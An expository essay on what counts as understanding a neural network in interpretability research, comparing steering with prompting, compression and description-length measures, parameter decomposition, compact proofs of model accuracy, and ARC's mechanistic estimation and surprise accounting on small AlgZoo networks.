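The best-known comparison of steering with simpler methods is Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*. They tested methods on hundreds of concepts in two Gemma models, and gave each response a score of 0, 1 or 2 for the concept, the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

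score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Scores of 2, 2 and 1 have a harmonic mean of 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5, and a zero for any of the three makes the overall score zero. A method therefore can't score well by forcing in the concept at the expense of everything else.

Prompting came first and retraining second. Most steering methods were well behind, although one that Wu and colleagues designed themselves was competitive. Methods based on activations, including the difference of averages, were best at detecting whether a text contains a concept, so a direction can be good for detecting a concept even if it is poor at producing it.

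Sparse autoencoders did badly at both tasks. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, called features, using only a few at a time. Researchers label the features, with names such as "baseball", and steer the model by fixing a feature at a high value.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, suspected that the labels were part of the problem. They relabelled features using posts from Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer network whose users tag their posts. They labelled a feature "baseball" if it was active on posts with that tag and rarely on others. After some further selection, and with a separate strength for each feature, steering worked almost as well as LoRA, a form of retraining that changes only a small set of extra weights, but it still didn't match prompting.

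Jørgensen and Hansen note that comparing steering with prompting can seem unfair, since developers train these models to follow instructions. That matters when judging which tool has more potential. For a test of understanding, though, prompting is a useful baseline because it requires no knowledge of the network's internals, so it indicates how much control someone can have without that knowledge. Steering that does no better than prompting may still be informative, but the evidence of understanding has to come from how specific the effect was and how well the researcher predicted it.

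### A handle on behaviour and a variable the network uses

If a vector v for politeness passes every part of the test, we know that the output changes with α when someone adds αv. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that this doesn't establish that the model has an internal politeness variable and that v is it. For that to be true, the model would have to compute politeness along this direction and then use the result without the intervention. They call what steering finds a "control handle".

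A vector that changes a model's behaviour may not represent a variable the model itself uses. The vector may mix several concepts, other vectors may work equally well, or the effect may rely on a shortcut that the model's ordinary computation doesn't take. Interpretability papers may often claim more than their methods support. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers and found that the wording of about half could be read as doing so. They stress that this may reflect loose terminology more than unreliable findings.

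The ten-weight network has this problem. The vector (1, 0) steers it perfectly, even though the first unit doesn't always store the first number. When that number is negative, the first unit holds 0 and the second unit holds the number's size. If we take our contrasting examples from negative numbers, the same procedure gives a different vector, (0, −1), which has the same effect on the output.

Setting the first unit to a fixed value exposes the mistake. If the unit stored the first number, setting it to 2 on the input (−0.5, 1.8) would make the network behave as if that number were 2 and report that the second is smaller. Instead, the activations become (2, 0.5), the difference is 1.5, and the network reports that the first is smaller. Adding a vector hid the mistake because the unit's value still depended partly on the input. Setting the value removes that dependence and so meets Woodward's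 first condition, which adding a vector does not.

The carry signal in Llama 3.1 8B may be a real example of a handle, since the model could add almost as well without it.

A defender of control can accept all of this. On Woodward's account, the first unit is a cause of the network's answer, because intervening on it changes the answer. The mistake was to add a claim about what the unit stands for, and another intervention was enough to correct it. Most of the evidence that Joshi and colleagues ask for would also come from interventions. They want to see that the vector works on different kinds of input, that its effects stay confined, and that interventions on it combine properly with the rest of the computation, ideally as part of a causal abstraction. These are harder control tests, so their argument is better understood as an objection to easy tests than as an objection to control as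 a criterion.

Jørgensen and Hansen's experiment suggests what a harder test might look like. They label each feature from the texts on which it is active, then check whether steering with it produces text of the same kind. A feature that is active on text about baseball and also makes the model write about baseball is more likely to be something the model uses than a vector trained only to change the output, which can succeed even if the model doesn't otherwise use it. The evidence is weaker because they also selected features with a score that estimates how well they steer. But they report that features chosen only for their match with the tags were also surprisingly good at producing the labelled concepts.

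A 2025 proposal by Neel Nanda and colleagues, discussed by Joshi and colleagues, would judge interpretability by success on well-chosen practical tasks. By that standard, a politeness vector succeeds if it makes the model more polite, whatever it corresponds to inside the network. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on one task supports expectations about another only if it rules out explanations that would work on the first and fail on the second.

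The practical view seems right for someone who can test a vector on the prompts it will be used with and stop using it when it fails. It is much harder to accept for someone who has to rely on the vector on untested prompts. A vector that changes behaviour without representing a variable the network uses can stop working when the inputs change, and successful tests don't show when that will happen.

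## Compression: a short description that reproduces the computation

Compression is a more demanding test than control, because the description has to cover a whole computation and still be short. A researcher can steer a model with one well-chosen vector without describing the rest of the network.

The usual measure of shortness is description length, the number of bits it takes to state something in a fixed language. A description can be useful without being exactly right, so the measure has two parts. If H is a hypothesis and D is the data it should account for, then

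L(D) = L(H) + L(D | H)

The first term is the length of the hypothesis's description. The second is the length of the corrections needed wherever the hypothesis fails. The description and corrections together form a two-part code, and the minimum description length principle is to prefer the hypothesis with the smallest total length.

A rule can be much shorter than the table it reproduces, as in addition modulo 113. The numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again, like the hours on a clock, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The full table of sums has 113 × 113 = 12,769 entries. Each entry is one of 113 numbers and takes log₂ 113 ≈ 6.82 bits, so the table takes about 87,000 bits. The rule `(a+b)%113` has nine characters, or 72 bits at eight bits per character.

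Suppose a network has learned this task but gets 100 of the sums wrong. We can describe its outputs by stating the rule and listing the exceptions. Each exception takes 13.6 bits to identify the sum and 6.8 bits to give the wrong answer, so the total is about 2,100 bits. With more than about 4,250 exceptions, a third of the table, this description would be longer than the table. If the answers had no pattern, probably no description would be shorter than the table. Fewer than one in 500 strings of a given length can be shortened by ten bits or more, because there are too few short descriptions for them all.

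### Outputs, steps and file size

The rule reproduces the network's outputs but not necessarily its steps. A network could look up each answer, or add the numbers and subtract 113 when the total is 113 or more. It could also turn each number into an angle, in steps of 1/113 of a turn, and add the angles, because 113 steps make a full turn. All three methods give the same 12,769 answers. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* calls agreement on outputs behavioural faithfulness. An explanation is explanatorily faithful if its intermediate values also closely match the network's activations. A description must meet this second condition to reproduce the computation as well as its results.

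Engineers can shrink a network's file by pruning, which deletes weights that matter little, or by quantising, which stores each weight with fewer bits. If our network has 10,000 weights, it takes 320,000 bits at 32 bits per weight and 80,000 at eight. The smaller file is shorter than the table of answers but no easier to follow than the original file. Lillicrap and Kording reported in 2019 that networks trained on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs, could not readily be reduced below about 100,000 parameters, and that people still couldn't read the reduced versions.

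The size of the file can still indicate how complex a network's solution is. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) compressed Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and measured how much compression each could take before its error rose by a set amount. A network that has memorised its training data should tolerate less compression than one that has found a general solution, because memorising uses more of its capacity. They also proved that there is a two-part code whose excess length over an ideal code grows roughly as λ log n for n data points, where λ, the learning coefficient, is lower when the weights need less precision. In the quantisation experiments, estimates of λ were linearly related to compressibility over much of training. These measurements could help detect memorisation, but they don't show what algorithm the network uses.

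### Why understanding might be compression

Queloz and Beckmann regard compression as a by-product of understanding, whereas Wilkenfeld (2019), in *Understanding as Compression*, holds that understanding consists of compression. On this account, one person understands something better than another to the extent that they can generate more useful information about it from a shorter, accurate description. They need both the description and the ability to derive that information from it.

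Wilkenfeld's main example is a fellow student who memorised an entire logic proof to save time in an exam. If he had forgotten one step, even a trivial one, he would have been lost. A logician remembers some rules and strategies and can rebuild the proof from them. The logician may well know fewer facts by heart than a student who has just crammed, so they differ in how much they can produce from what they remember.

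Compression also helps predict new cases. Measurements contain random errors, and a curve complicated enough to pass through every data point fits those errors too, so it tends to predict new points badly. But Wilkenfeld admits that for a fixed set of 22 points, a tenth-degree polynomial may be a shorter description than the true quadratic with a list of 22 errors. He accepts that the polynomial would then give a better understanding of those points, but not of any others. Anyone who fits a description to a fixed set of a network's inputs has the same problem.

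On this account, zipping a file doesn't improve anyone's understanding, because nobody can unpack a zip file in their head. Someone who only knows which button starts a program that makes the predictions also understands little, because the representation is not in their mind.

Lillicrap and Kording make the weaker claim that a compact description is necessary for understanding, at least so far. They value compact descriptions because they help people do more, such as produce variants of an idea for new problems. Their example is tic-tac-toe, which has 255,168 possible games, though a player who follows just three rules can't be beaten. Nobody knows a compact way to evaluate a position in Go.

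### Short code, unreadable network

Lillicrap and Kording also give an apparent counterexample to the idea that a short description is enough to understand a network. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but training produces millions of weights whose workings nobody can explain. This is a counterexample if the code counts as a description of the trained network.

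One reply is that the training code doesn't determine the network by itself. The description must also include the training data and the random seed, a number that fixes the initial weights and the order of the examples, because changing either the data or the seed changes the weights. The seed takes perhaps 32 bits, but a large collection of photographs usually takes more storage than the classifier trained on it, so the complete description is not short.

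This fits Lillicrap and Kording's view that most of the information in a working network comes from the world. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them, and they couldn't derive these facts from a general principle. Lillicrap and Kording therefore divide a description into compact principles, such as the architecture and the learning rule, and data that can't be compressed.

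For modular addition, however, counting the data doesn't help, because nine characters describe it. A hundred lines of training code, at 40 characters each, take 32,000 bits, and the rule and the seed bring the total to about 32,100. That is a tenth of the length of our 320,000-bit file, and with the software and hardware fixed, it determines every weight, and therefore every output and intermediate step. Yet someone who reads it learns the task but not which method the network uses. To find that out, they would have to run the training and study the result. The data and the seed should be counted, but the reader also has to be able to unpack the description, as Wilkenfeld requires.

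In *What Does It Mean to Understand?*, Ierusalem and Senin (2019) doubt that code is easier to understand because it is shorter. They argue that we would still understand 10,000 lines of code better than a network with 1,000 weights, because we can say how a mistake in the code affects everything else. That seems right, and it suggests that Lillicrap and Kording's contrast is partly between something people designed and something they didn't.

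### Description length for sparse features

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat a sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds a model's activations from a few features at a time, as a code for sending those activations to a friend. For each token, the sender lists which features are active and how strongly. If L₀ features are active out of a dictionary of D, and each strength takes B bits, the message takes at most about

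L₀ × (B + log₂ D) bits

For one dictionary trained on the language model GPT-2, with 65 active features out of 25,000 and 7 bits per strength, this comes to 1,405 bits per token. Sending all 768 activations directly at the same precision takes 5,376 bits. If every possible text of 128 tokens had its own feature, only one feature would ever be active, and the description would take about 2,006 bits. The paper gives 13,993 for this case because it multiplies the two terms in the brackets, which the formula adds. The sparse code is still the shortest, but by a much smaller margin than the paper's figures suggest.

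The comparison favours the sparse code in two other ways. The total leaves out the bits needed to correct the rebuilt activations, which capture only 93% of the variance. It also leaves out the dictionary, which takes about 134 million bits at 7 bits per number. The second omission is minor because saving 3,971 bits per token offsets the dictionary after about 34,000 tokens.

Researchers often train these dictionaries to use as few active features as possible, but this doesn't always make the description shorter. Suppose half of all objects are red and half are round, independently of each other. The features "red" and "round" take one bit each, or 2 bits per object, and one is active on average. We could instead use "red only", "round only" and "both", each active a quarter of the time. The average number of active features falls to 0.75, but the description grows to 3 × 0.81 = 2.43 bits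 per object. The extra feature would shorten the description only if redness and roundness usually occurred together.

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey tried this on handwritten digits, comparing equally accurate dictionaries. Those with many active features contained dots and fragments, and the sparsest contained near-copies of whole digits. The dictionary with the shortest description contained pen strokes that several digits could share. The result is encouraging, but the images are simple, and the strokes were judged meaningful only by how they look.

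*Structuring Sparsity* (2026) shortens the message by grouping features that become active together into blocks, so the sender only has to name the active blocks. If 4,000 features are grouped into 1,000 blocks of four, naming 10 active blocks takes 78 bits, while naming their 40 features individually takes 319 bits. In the paper's experiments, descriptions were shortest with two to four dimensions per block.

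### Splitting the weights into simple parts

Features describe activations, which are the results of a computation. To describe the steps, some researchers break up the weights instead. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) look for components that add up to the original weights and are as simple as possible, with few of them needed for any given input. Their method recovered the mechanisms of three toy networks, which they already knew, with small errors. Requiring the components to add up to the weights is stricter than requiring the right outputs, since different weights can produce the same behaviour.

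*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) made the method easier to scale, and *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) adapted it to sequences. In "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager", the second "bank" probably matters more to "manager" than the first, so a component's importance must be able to vary by position.

The newest version is the first to cover a full language model, a four-layer one with 67 million parameters. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, proceed as follows:

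1. Write each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices, each of which reads one direction in the activations and writes one direction. A matrix of 768 by 3,072 has 2.4 million entries, but a rank-one matrix of that shape takes only 768 + 3,072 = 3,840 numbers.
2. Train a second network to estimate how important each part is at each position in a text, from 0 to 1.
3. Multiply each part by a number between its importance and 1. This leaves essential parts whole and shrinks unimportant ones by any amount.
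4. Adjust the parts and the importance estimates so that the output changes as little as possible, even when an adversarial search chooses the numbers in step 3 to do the most damage. At the same time, keep the importances low.

The adversary prevents the components from being just a lookup table. Without it, one could invent a separate component for every training input and declare it the only important one for that input. Each input would then need only one component, and every output would be perfect. But if the unimportant components may stay on in any combination, the invented components interfere with one another and the scheme fails.

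The finished decomposition uses 9,972 parts, of which an average of 205 are important at each position. Bushnaq and colleagues compared its prediction error with the original network's, and worked out at what point in training the original had the same error.

| Parts switched on | Prediction error | Share of the original's training |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts | 2.72 | 82% |
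| Unimportant parts shrunk at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only parts with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only parts with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The short description therefore matches a network that had done about an eighth of its training. It is also fragile. The divergence from the original's predictions, where 0 means identical, was 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial search and 25 after 160 steps. Bushnaq and colleagues think much more robustness is achievable, though they don't want complete robustness, because an adversary can exploit noise in parts that play almost no role.

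Whether this counts as compression depends on what is being described. The parts in use take between 15 and 38 million numbers, depending on which matrices they belong to, and the original matrices have 28 million, so the full catalogue may be no shorter than the weights. The description is shorter at each position in a text, where 205 parts amount to 1% to 3% of the original numbers. Predicting which parts a new input will use requires the second network, which has over 400 million weights going by the dimensions Bushnaq and colleagues list, several times as many as the language model. A reader who already has the list of parts for an input doesn't need the second network.

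Many of the parts are interpretable. For instance, two in the second layer work together to detect "it" followed by a form of "to be". But Bushnaq and colleagues say that a short list of weights is only a proxy for a short account of the computation. They can trace which parts influence others, but they have not yet described how the parts combine in the non-linear steps between matrices.

### Adding the cost of human concepts

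None of these measures counts the work of relating the parts to ideas a person already has. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* proposed one that does in May 2026. Compositional description length applies to a network M whose components f are connected according to a wiring diagram W, together with an interpretation I that relates the components to human concepts:

L(M, I) = L(W) + Σ L(f) + L(I)

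The first two terms together give the length of the structural description, which covers the wiring and what each component does. The last term is the length of the description that relates the components to human concepts.

The paper proves that the shortest statement of the explanation is never longer than this total. The network's function can be rebuilt from the components and the wiring, so describing the function takes no more bits than describing both. Applying the interpretation to the function gives the explanation, so stating the explanation takes no more bits than describing the function and the interpretation together. A smaller total lowers this upper bound, but it doesn't prove that the shortest statement has become shorter.

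So far the paper has applied the measure only to a worked example, a classifier of animals and their colours with 64 inputs and four outputs. At 8 bits per weight and 16 per component or wire, describing the classifier as a single block takes 3 × 16 + 256 × 8 = 2,096 bits. Dividing it into three components reduces this to 1,824, and removing a connection between the animal and colour pathways reduces it to 1,744.

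These figures count only the bits needed to describe the structure, not those needed to relate its components to human concepts. The last step saves 80 bits of structure, but the total would rise if it made the components more than 80 bits harder to relate to those concepts. The paper plausibly argues that separating animals from colours makes this no harder, but there is no procedure for measuring the difficulty, which differs between readers. The proposed remedy is to choose a language in which structures that people find easy, such as sparse or hierarchical ones, have short descriptions. With the right language, structural compression is sure to reduce the total, but someone would still have to test on people whether the language is right.

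### Which language, and which reader

A choice of language can also make a description look short when it isn't. In a language with a one-letter name for GPT-2, GPT-2 has a one-letter description. The standard reply is that a program in one general-purpose language can be run in another by adding a translator, so the shortest descriptions in languages A and B differ by a limited amount:

|L_A(x) − L_B(x)| ≤ c

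The constant c depends on the two languages but not on x. Wilkenfeld uses this kind of result to argue that the choice of language hardly matters if the language is expressive enough and the data rich enough. That is reasonable for a dictionary of 134 million bits, but a translator between languages could easily be longer than a 72-bit rule. When explanations are short, the choice of language may determine which one is shortest. Researchers can at least fix the language before they compare explanations, which prevents cheating but doesn't make the choice objective.

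Another objection is that the shortest description may be unreadable. Logicians can replace "not", "and" and "or" with a single symbol, the Sheffer stroke, where P|Q means that P and Q are not both true. "Not P" becomes P|P, and "P or Q" becomes (P|P)|(Q|Q). The system has fewer basic symbols but is harder to understand, as Paul Humphreys pointed out in criticising earlier theories that equated understanding with unification. Wilkenfeld replies that most people would have to memorise such a system by brute force, so it doesn't count as compression. This protects the theory, but it means that scoring the test requires knowing what a given person can use as well as counting bits.

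Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey deal with this by also requiring that a reader be able to understand each feature separately, and that the explanation of several features be the sum of their separate explanations. Otherwise, a reader would have to consider over 300 million pairs of features in a dictionary of 25,000.

Some networks may have no short description. Lillicrap and Kording expect this of any system that performs a broad range of tasks as well as people do, because more compressed versions tend to perform worse. A commenter on the Alignment Forum post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* has a similar doubt, because things "don't seem very sparse in Transformers", but also thinks small transformers may have short, readable explanations, since the world they model probably does.

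A network can have a long total description and still work in a simple way. For example, it might recall the capitals of nearly 200 countries using one lookup procedure. The list of capitals can't be reduced to a rule, but once we know the procedure, we understand how the network recalls them. It is therefore more informative to report the length of the procedure and the length of the facts separately. This idea comes from Lillicrap and Kording's division between principles and data, although they apply it to how a network learns and not to how it works after training. They also accept that an approximate description can be useful for prediction, as temperature and pressure are for a gas, but they doubt that such a description could perform a complex task. Failing to find a shorter description doesn't prove that none exists, because no general procedure can establish that a description is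 the shortest possible.

### Simplicity among the explanatory virtues

Shortness is only one reason to prefer an explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, collect the qualities that make an explanation more likely to be true from four traditions in the philosophy of science:

- Bayesian: accuracy, precision (ruling out a lot) and prior probability, along with measures of how well the explanation accounts for observations one by one and together
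- Thomas Kuhn's: consistency, simplicity and fruitfulness, which is success on new observations, as well as accuracy and scope
- David Deutsch's, following Karl Popper: being falsifiable and being hard to vary
- Nomological: an appeal to general laws

They require any explanation in mechanistic interpretability to be falsifiable and to give a causal mechanism. For choosing between valid explanations, they rate simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary as the most important virtues.

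Simplicity can be measured in several ways. Parsimony is the number of things an explanation posits, conciseness is its description length, and complexity is the length of the shortest program that generates it. These can rank explanations differently, as they did for the red and round objects, where the code with fewer active features was longer. Proof length is another candidate, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider the right definition an open question.

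The two-part code captures whether an explanation is hard to vary, as well as how simple it is. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation E hard to vary if no small edit would increase log P(data | E) − k(E), where k(E) is the complexity of E. The negative of this quantity is the length of a two-part code, in which k(E) is the length of the hypothesis and −log P(data | E) is the length of what the hypothesis leaves unexplained. An explanation is therefore hard to vary if no small edit would shorten its two-part code.

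Fruitfulness is separate, because it depends on data that nobody had when they chose the explanation. In the bracket experiment by Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, the counting rule is shorter than the nesting rule and fits the familiar strings just as well. Anyone choosing by length would have picked the counting rule for every network and been wrong about the networks that mostly followed the nesting rule on unfamiliar strings.

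## Proofs and estimates derived from the weights

A short explanation is more convincing if people can also use it to work out something they would otherwise have to measure, such as the network's average performance, which normally requires many runs. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) use an explanation to prove a lower bound on a network's accuracy in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants estimates that need not be proven but are at least as good as those from random sampling with the same amount of computation.

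### Turning an explanation into a proof

Gross and colleagues trained 151 one-layer transformers, each with a single attention head and a different random starting point, to report the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The networks' average accuracy is 99.92%.

The networks all work in much the same way. The head gives larger numbers more attention, about 3.4 times as much for every increase of one, and copies the number it attends to. In the sequence (5, 12, 40, 20), the 40 therefore gets tens of billions of times as much attention as the 20. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but only one sequence in 7,000 contains only such small numbers.

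To turn this account into a proof, Gross and colleagues write a program that reads a network's weights and calculates a figure b. They then prove that, for any network with this architecture,

b ≤ accuracy over all possible inputs

The mathematical argument is fairly short and the same for every network, so the proof's length depends mainly on how much the program calculates. Gross and colleagues measure the calculation in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition. They measure the bound's tightness by dividing b by the true accuracy.

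It is easy to keep a proof's computation low or its bound tight if the other doesn't matter. Proving that accuracy is at least zero takes no computation, while running the network on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) sequences gives the exact accuracy but takes a great deal. An explanation is useful if it greatly reduces the computation the proof needs without making the bound much looser.

The first way to reduce the computation relies on how attention works. The head outputs a weighted average of what it copies from each position, so a mixture of 5 and 12 should interfere with copying the 40 no more than the worse of the two would. Gross and colleagues prove a version of this. They consider simplified sequences that keep the largest number and the last number, and contain at most one other value from the original. If the network is right on all of these, it is right on the original too. The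 program can then check combinations of three numbers instead of four. It also assumes the worst possible order, which makes the estimate only slightly more pessimistic because order hardly affects these networks.

To use less computation, a proof has to avoid checking combinations of three numbers, and avoiding them requires the full explanation. Attention barely depends on the last number and rises steadily with the size of the number attended to, so the program can group all sufficiently small numbers together and assume the worst case for them. Gross and colleagues compare this to an ablation, except that an ordinary ablation removes whatever the explanation leaves out, while a proof has to set it to the worst possible values.

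| Proof | FLOPs | Proved accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% | 2³⁰ |
| Check combinations of three numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Check combinations of two numbers | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| The same, with simplified attention scores | 2²² | 67.5% | 2¹² |

The last column, unexplained dimensionality, measures how much the explanation leaves out. It is the number of free parameters still needed to describe the network's behaviour if the structure assumed by the proof is correct. Running every sequence assumes no structure, so it leaves one free parameter for each of the 64 output scores on each of the 2²⁴ sequences, or 2³⁰ in all.

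The proof that checks combinations of three numbers offers the best trade-off between computation and tightness of the bound. It takes about a four-millionth of the computation needed to run every sequence, and its bound is less than five percentage points below the true accuracy. Reducing the computation by a further factor of about 16 lowers the bound by another 25 points.

Across the 102 proof strategies that Gross and colleagues tried, those that needed less computation tended to leave fewer dimensions unexplained. Some of this is probably built in, because a proof that examines fewer cases has to assume more about the rest. The bound also depends on how well a proof uses the model's structure. Suppose part of a score is the sum of f = 10y and g = z − 10y, where y and z are each 0 or 1. The smallest possible sum is 0. Minimising f and g separately gives 0 and −10, a total of −10, because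 it sets y to 0 in f and to 1 in g. If we know that g depends mostly on y, we can move its average over z, which is 0.5 − 10y, into the first part. The first part is then always 0.5 and the remainder is at least −0.5, so we get the correct minimum of 0. Without this step, the proof based on combinations of two numbers guarantees an accuracy of only 34.9%.

A loose bound can also be a sign that the explanation departs from what the network does. The simplified attention scores keep only the strongest pattern in the matrix that produces them. When Gross and colleagues applied the same type of proof to the 151 networks, the bounds tended to be tighter for networks in which this pattern was more dominant.

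### Small errors that add up

The method worked poorly when the errors had no known pattern. The matrix of attention scores is a product of several matrices, and its strongest pattern approximates it very well. But when Gross and colleagues simplified each of those matrices separately, the bound became worthless. The errors in the separate matrices were small and didn't in fact combine badly, but a proof has to allow for the worst combination unless it can rule it out. Nobody knew a way to rule it out that was shorter than multiplying the matrices.

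If a calculation has 100 errors, each at most 0.01 in size, the total error can reach 1 when they all have the same sign. When their signs are random, the total is typically around 0.1. This gap widens as the number of errors grows, and a large network has a great many. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, readable explanation of why such errors don't accumulate.

They also couldn't do much to shorten the part of the proof that checks the copying, because they knew that the head copies but not how the weights achieve it. The networks had only one layer and a simple task, and people had already understood them by ordinary methods. The proofs showed nothing qualitatively new about them. At most they added detail, such as that a side route which bypasses the attention head contributes nearly the same thing whatever the last number is.

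Gross and colleagues suggest, as one remedy, giving up the guarantee and assuming that errors are typical. ARC, which funded their project, had already been developing this idea. Wu (2024), in *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, applied it to a similar task, estimating the average probability that a trained model gives to the largest of k distinct numbers. The result is a best guess and not a bound, so it can be too high or too low.

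### What makes an estimate mechanistic

ARC calls an estimate mechanistic if it is deduced from the network's structure rather than inferred from sampled runs. Suppose a network does something harmful only when three conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If the network's structure implies that the conditions are independent, their probabilities can be multiplied to give an estimate of 10⁻¹⁸. Sampling couldn't produce this estimate, because nobody could run the network often enough to see the harm even once.

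The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has no formal definition of "mechanistic". *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), which gives one researcher's perspective, offers the rule of thumb that you should never assume behaviour you haven't seen resembles behaviour you have. Suppose a network has 1,024 possible inputs, and a rough analysis suggests that its average output is 0. We then run it on 100 inputs and get 1 every time. A pollster would conclude that the average is close to 1, but a mechanistic estimate has to be 100/1,024, or about 0.1, because the rule doesn't let those 100 results change the estimate for the other 924 inputs. The estimate can be 1 only if we can explain why the network always outputs 1.

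Given this restriction, it is surprising that ARC expects mechanistic estimates to keep up with sampling. If we run a network on N random inputs and average the outputs, the expected squared error is the variance of the output divided by N. The matching sampling principle, which the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) sets out, is the conjecture that a mechanistic estimator can always do at least as well with the same computation. More exactly:

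- For every architecture M, there is an estimator G.
- For every setting θ of the weights, there is an explanation π whose length is at most a fixed multiple of the length of θ.
- For every N, the estimator takes at most a fixed multiple of the time needed for N runs, is mechanistic, and satisfies the inequality below.

E_c[(G(θ, π, c, N) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ (1/N) × E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]]

The left side is the estimator's squared error, and the right side is the error of sampling. E stands for an average and Var for a variance, each over the variable written after it.

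The input has two parts, c and x, to prevent a simple form of cheating. If the input were only x, the explanation could just be the network's average output, and the estimator could repeat it. ARC therefore adds a random context, c, and asks for the average output in that context. The explanation is too short to list an answer for every context, so it has to contain information that helps the estimator with all of them.

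ARC believes the conjecture because it thinks unlikely behaviour should have an explanation. Suppose a rough analysis of a circuit with 100 input bits predicts that it outputs 1 half the time, but the true figure is 49%. Sampling needs about 10,000 runs to detect the difference. If the difference is too large to be chance, something must cause it. Perhaps several parts of the circuit reuse the same inputs, and the explanation can describe this reuse. Or perhaps only the first ten bits matter, and the circuit happens to output 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. Then the explanation only has to identify the ten bits, and the estimator can check every combination in about a tenth of the runs that sampling needs.

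This argument is for the principle's plausibility, and ARC offers no proof. The principle is also only that a suitable explanation exists. In ARC's second version, a program must write the explanation while the network trains, taking at most a fixed multiple of the training time.

### Counting surprise

ARC thinks that matching sampling is usually easier than fully understanding a network, and has a separate standard for the latter. Surprise accounting measures how many bits of coincidence remain once someone has an explanation:

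total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the performance, given the explanation

An event with probability p has a surprise of −log₂ p bits. If an explanation depends on a weight being positive when it could equally have been negative, that adds one bit. If it depends on two numbers agreeing to within 1 part in 2¹¹, that adds 11 bits. The total surprise has the same form as the two-part code for description length.

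ARC counts a network as fully understood when the total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of optimisation used to select its weights in training. If we tried 2⁴⁰ random networks and kept the best, we would expect it to have about 40 bits' worth of lucky properties, which would need no further explanation. If an explanation needs 400 bits of luck to account for a network selected with 40 bits of optimisation, some of that apparent luck must have a reason that the explanation leaves out.

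### Three networks from AlgZoo

ARC applied both standards to AlgZoo, a collection of networks it released in January 2026. The networks have 8 to 1,408 weights and are trained on simple tasks. ARC has spent the most time on those that take a list of numbers and output the position of the second largest.

With two numbers, the second largest is just the smaller. ARC's hand-built network with ten weights does this perfectly, while the trained network it is based on is wrong about once in 13,000 inputs. To explain this figure, ARC looked at the difference between the trained network's two output scores,

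Δ = a₀x₀ − a₁x₁

where x₀ and x₁ are the inputs and a₀ and a₁ are positive. The network says that the second number is smaller when Δ is positive. The two coefficients take different values in six wedge-shaped regions of the plane of possible inputs. In four of the regions, the network is right as long as the correct coefficient is the larger. The other two contain the line x₀ = x₁, where the right answer changes, so there the coefficients have to be almost equal. They agree to about 1 part in 2¹¹, or 2,048.

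The error rate follows from geometry. The network changes its answer along the line a₀x₀ = a₁x₁, whose slope differs from the correct value of 1 by about 1/2,048, so it is tilted about 1/4,096 of a radian from the correct line. The network is wrong in the two wedges between these lines, one on each side of the origin, which together cover about 1/2,048 of a radian. Inputs are equally likely to lie in any direction, so the error rate is about 1/(2π × 2,048), or 1 in 13,000, consistent with the measured rate. Estimating the rate this precisely by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

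The surprise comes to about 40 bits:

- 14 bits for the signs of the ten weights and for whether each of the four recurrent weights is larger or smaller than 1 in size
- 4 bits for which coefficient is larger in each of four regions
- 22 bits for the near-equality of the coefficients in the other two regions, at 11 bits each

The calculation leaves almost nothing unexplained, so the second term of the total is close to zero. ARC says 40 bits "plausibly matches" the optimisation that went into the network, because training probably had to make those coefficients nearly equal. This is reasonable, but nobody has measured that optimisation. The only firm limit is the size of the weights, which would be 320 bits at 32 bits each. The conclusion that the network is fully understood therefore depends partly on ARC's judgement.

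This approach also depends on the network being tiny. ARC checked the regions more or less one by one, and the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps. For a network that reads a longer list, the total surprise would soon exceed what the weights could hold, and the approach would take longer than sampling.

The next network has 32 weights, reads three numbers and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC used approximate symmetries between parts of the network to reduce the number of cases. Its estimates are about as efficient as sampling, and it thinks it "more-or-less" fully understands the network, though it is less sure than it was about the first one. The analysis was good enough to build an improved version by hand that is right 99.99% of the time.

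The method fails on a network with 432 weights, which has 16 units, reads ten numbers and has an accuracy of 95.3%. ARC decoded some of its units, starting with units 2 and 4, which together track the largest number so far. Unit 2 holds the largest number before the most recent one (or zero, if all the earlier numbers are negative), and unit 4 holds the amount by which the most recent number exceeds unit 2's value. If the list begins 0.5, 2, 1, then after two numbers they hold 0.5 and 1.5. At the third step, unit 2 adds these to get 2. Because 1 is not a new maximum, unit 4 calculates 1 − 2 = −1, which ReLU changes to 0.

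Three more units build on this pair. One computes the largest number so far minus the latest number. The other two do the same, but each leaves out one recent entry when finding the largest. ARC extended the idea into a hand-built network with 22 units, which finds the largest number with each of the ten positions left out in turn and is right 99% of the time.

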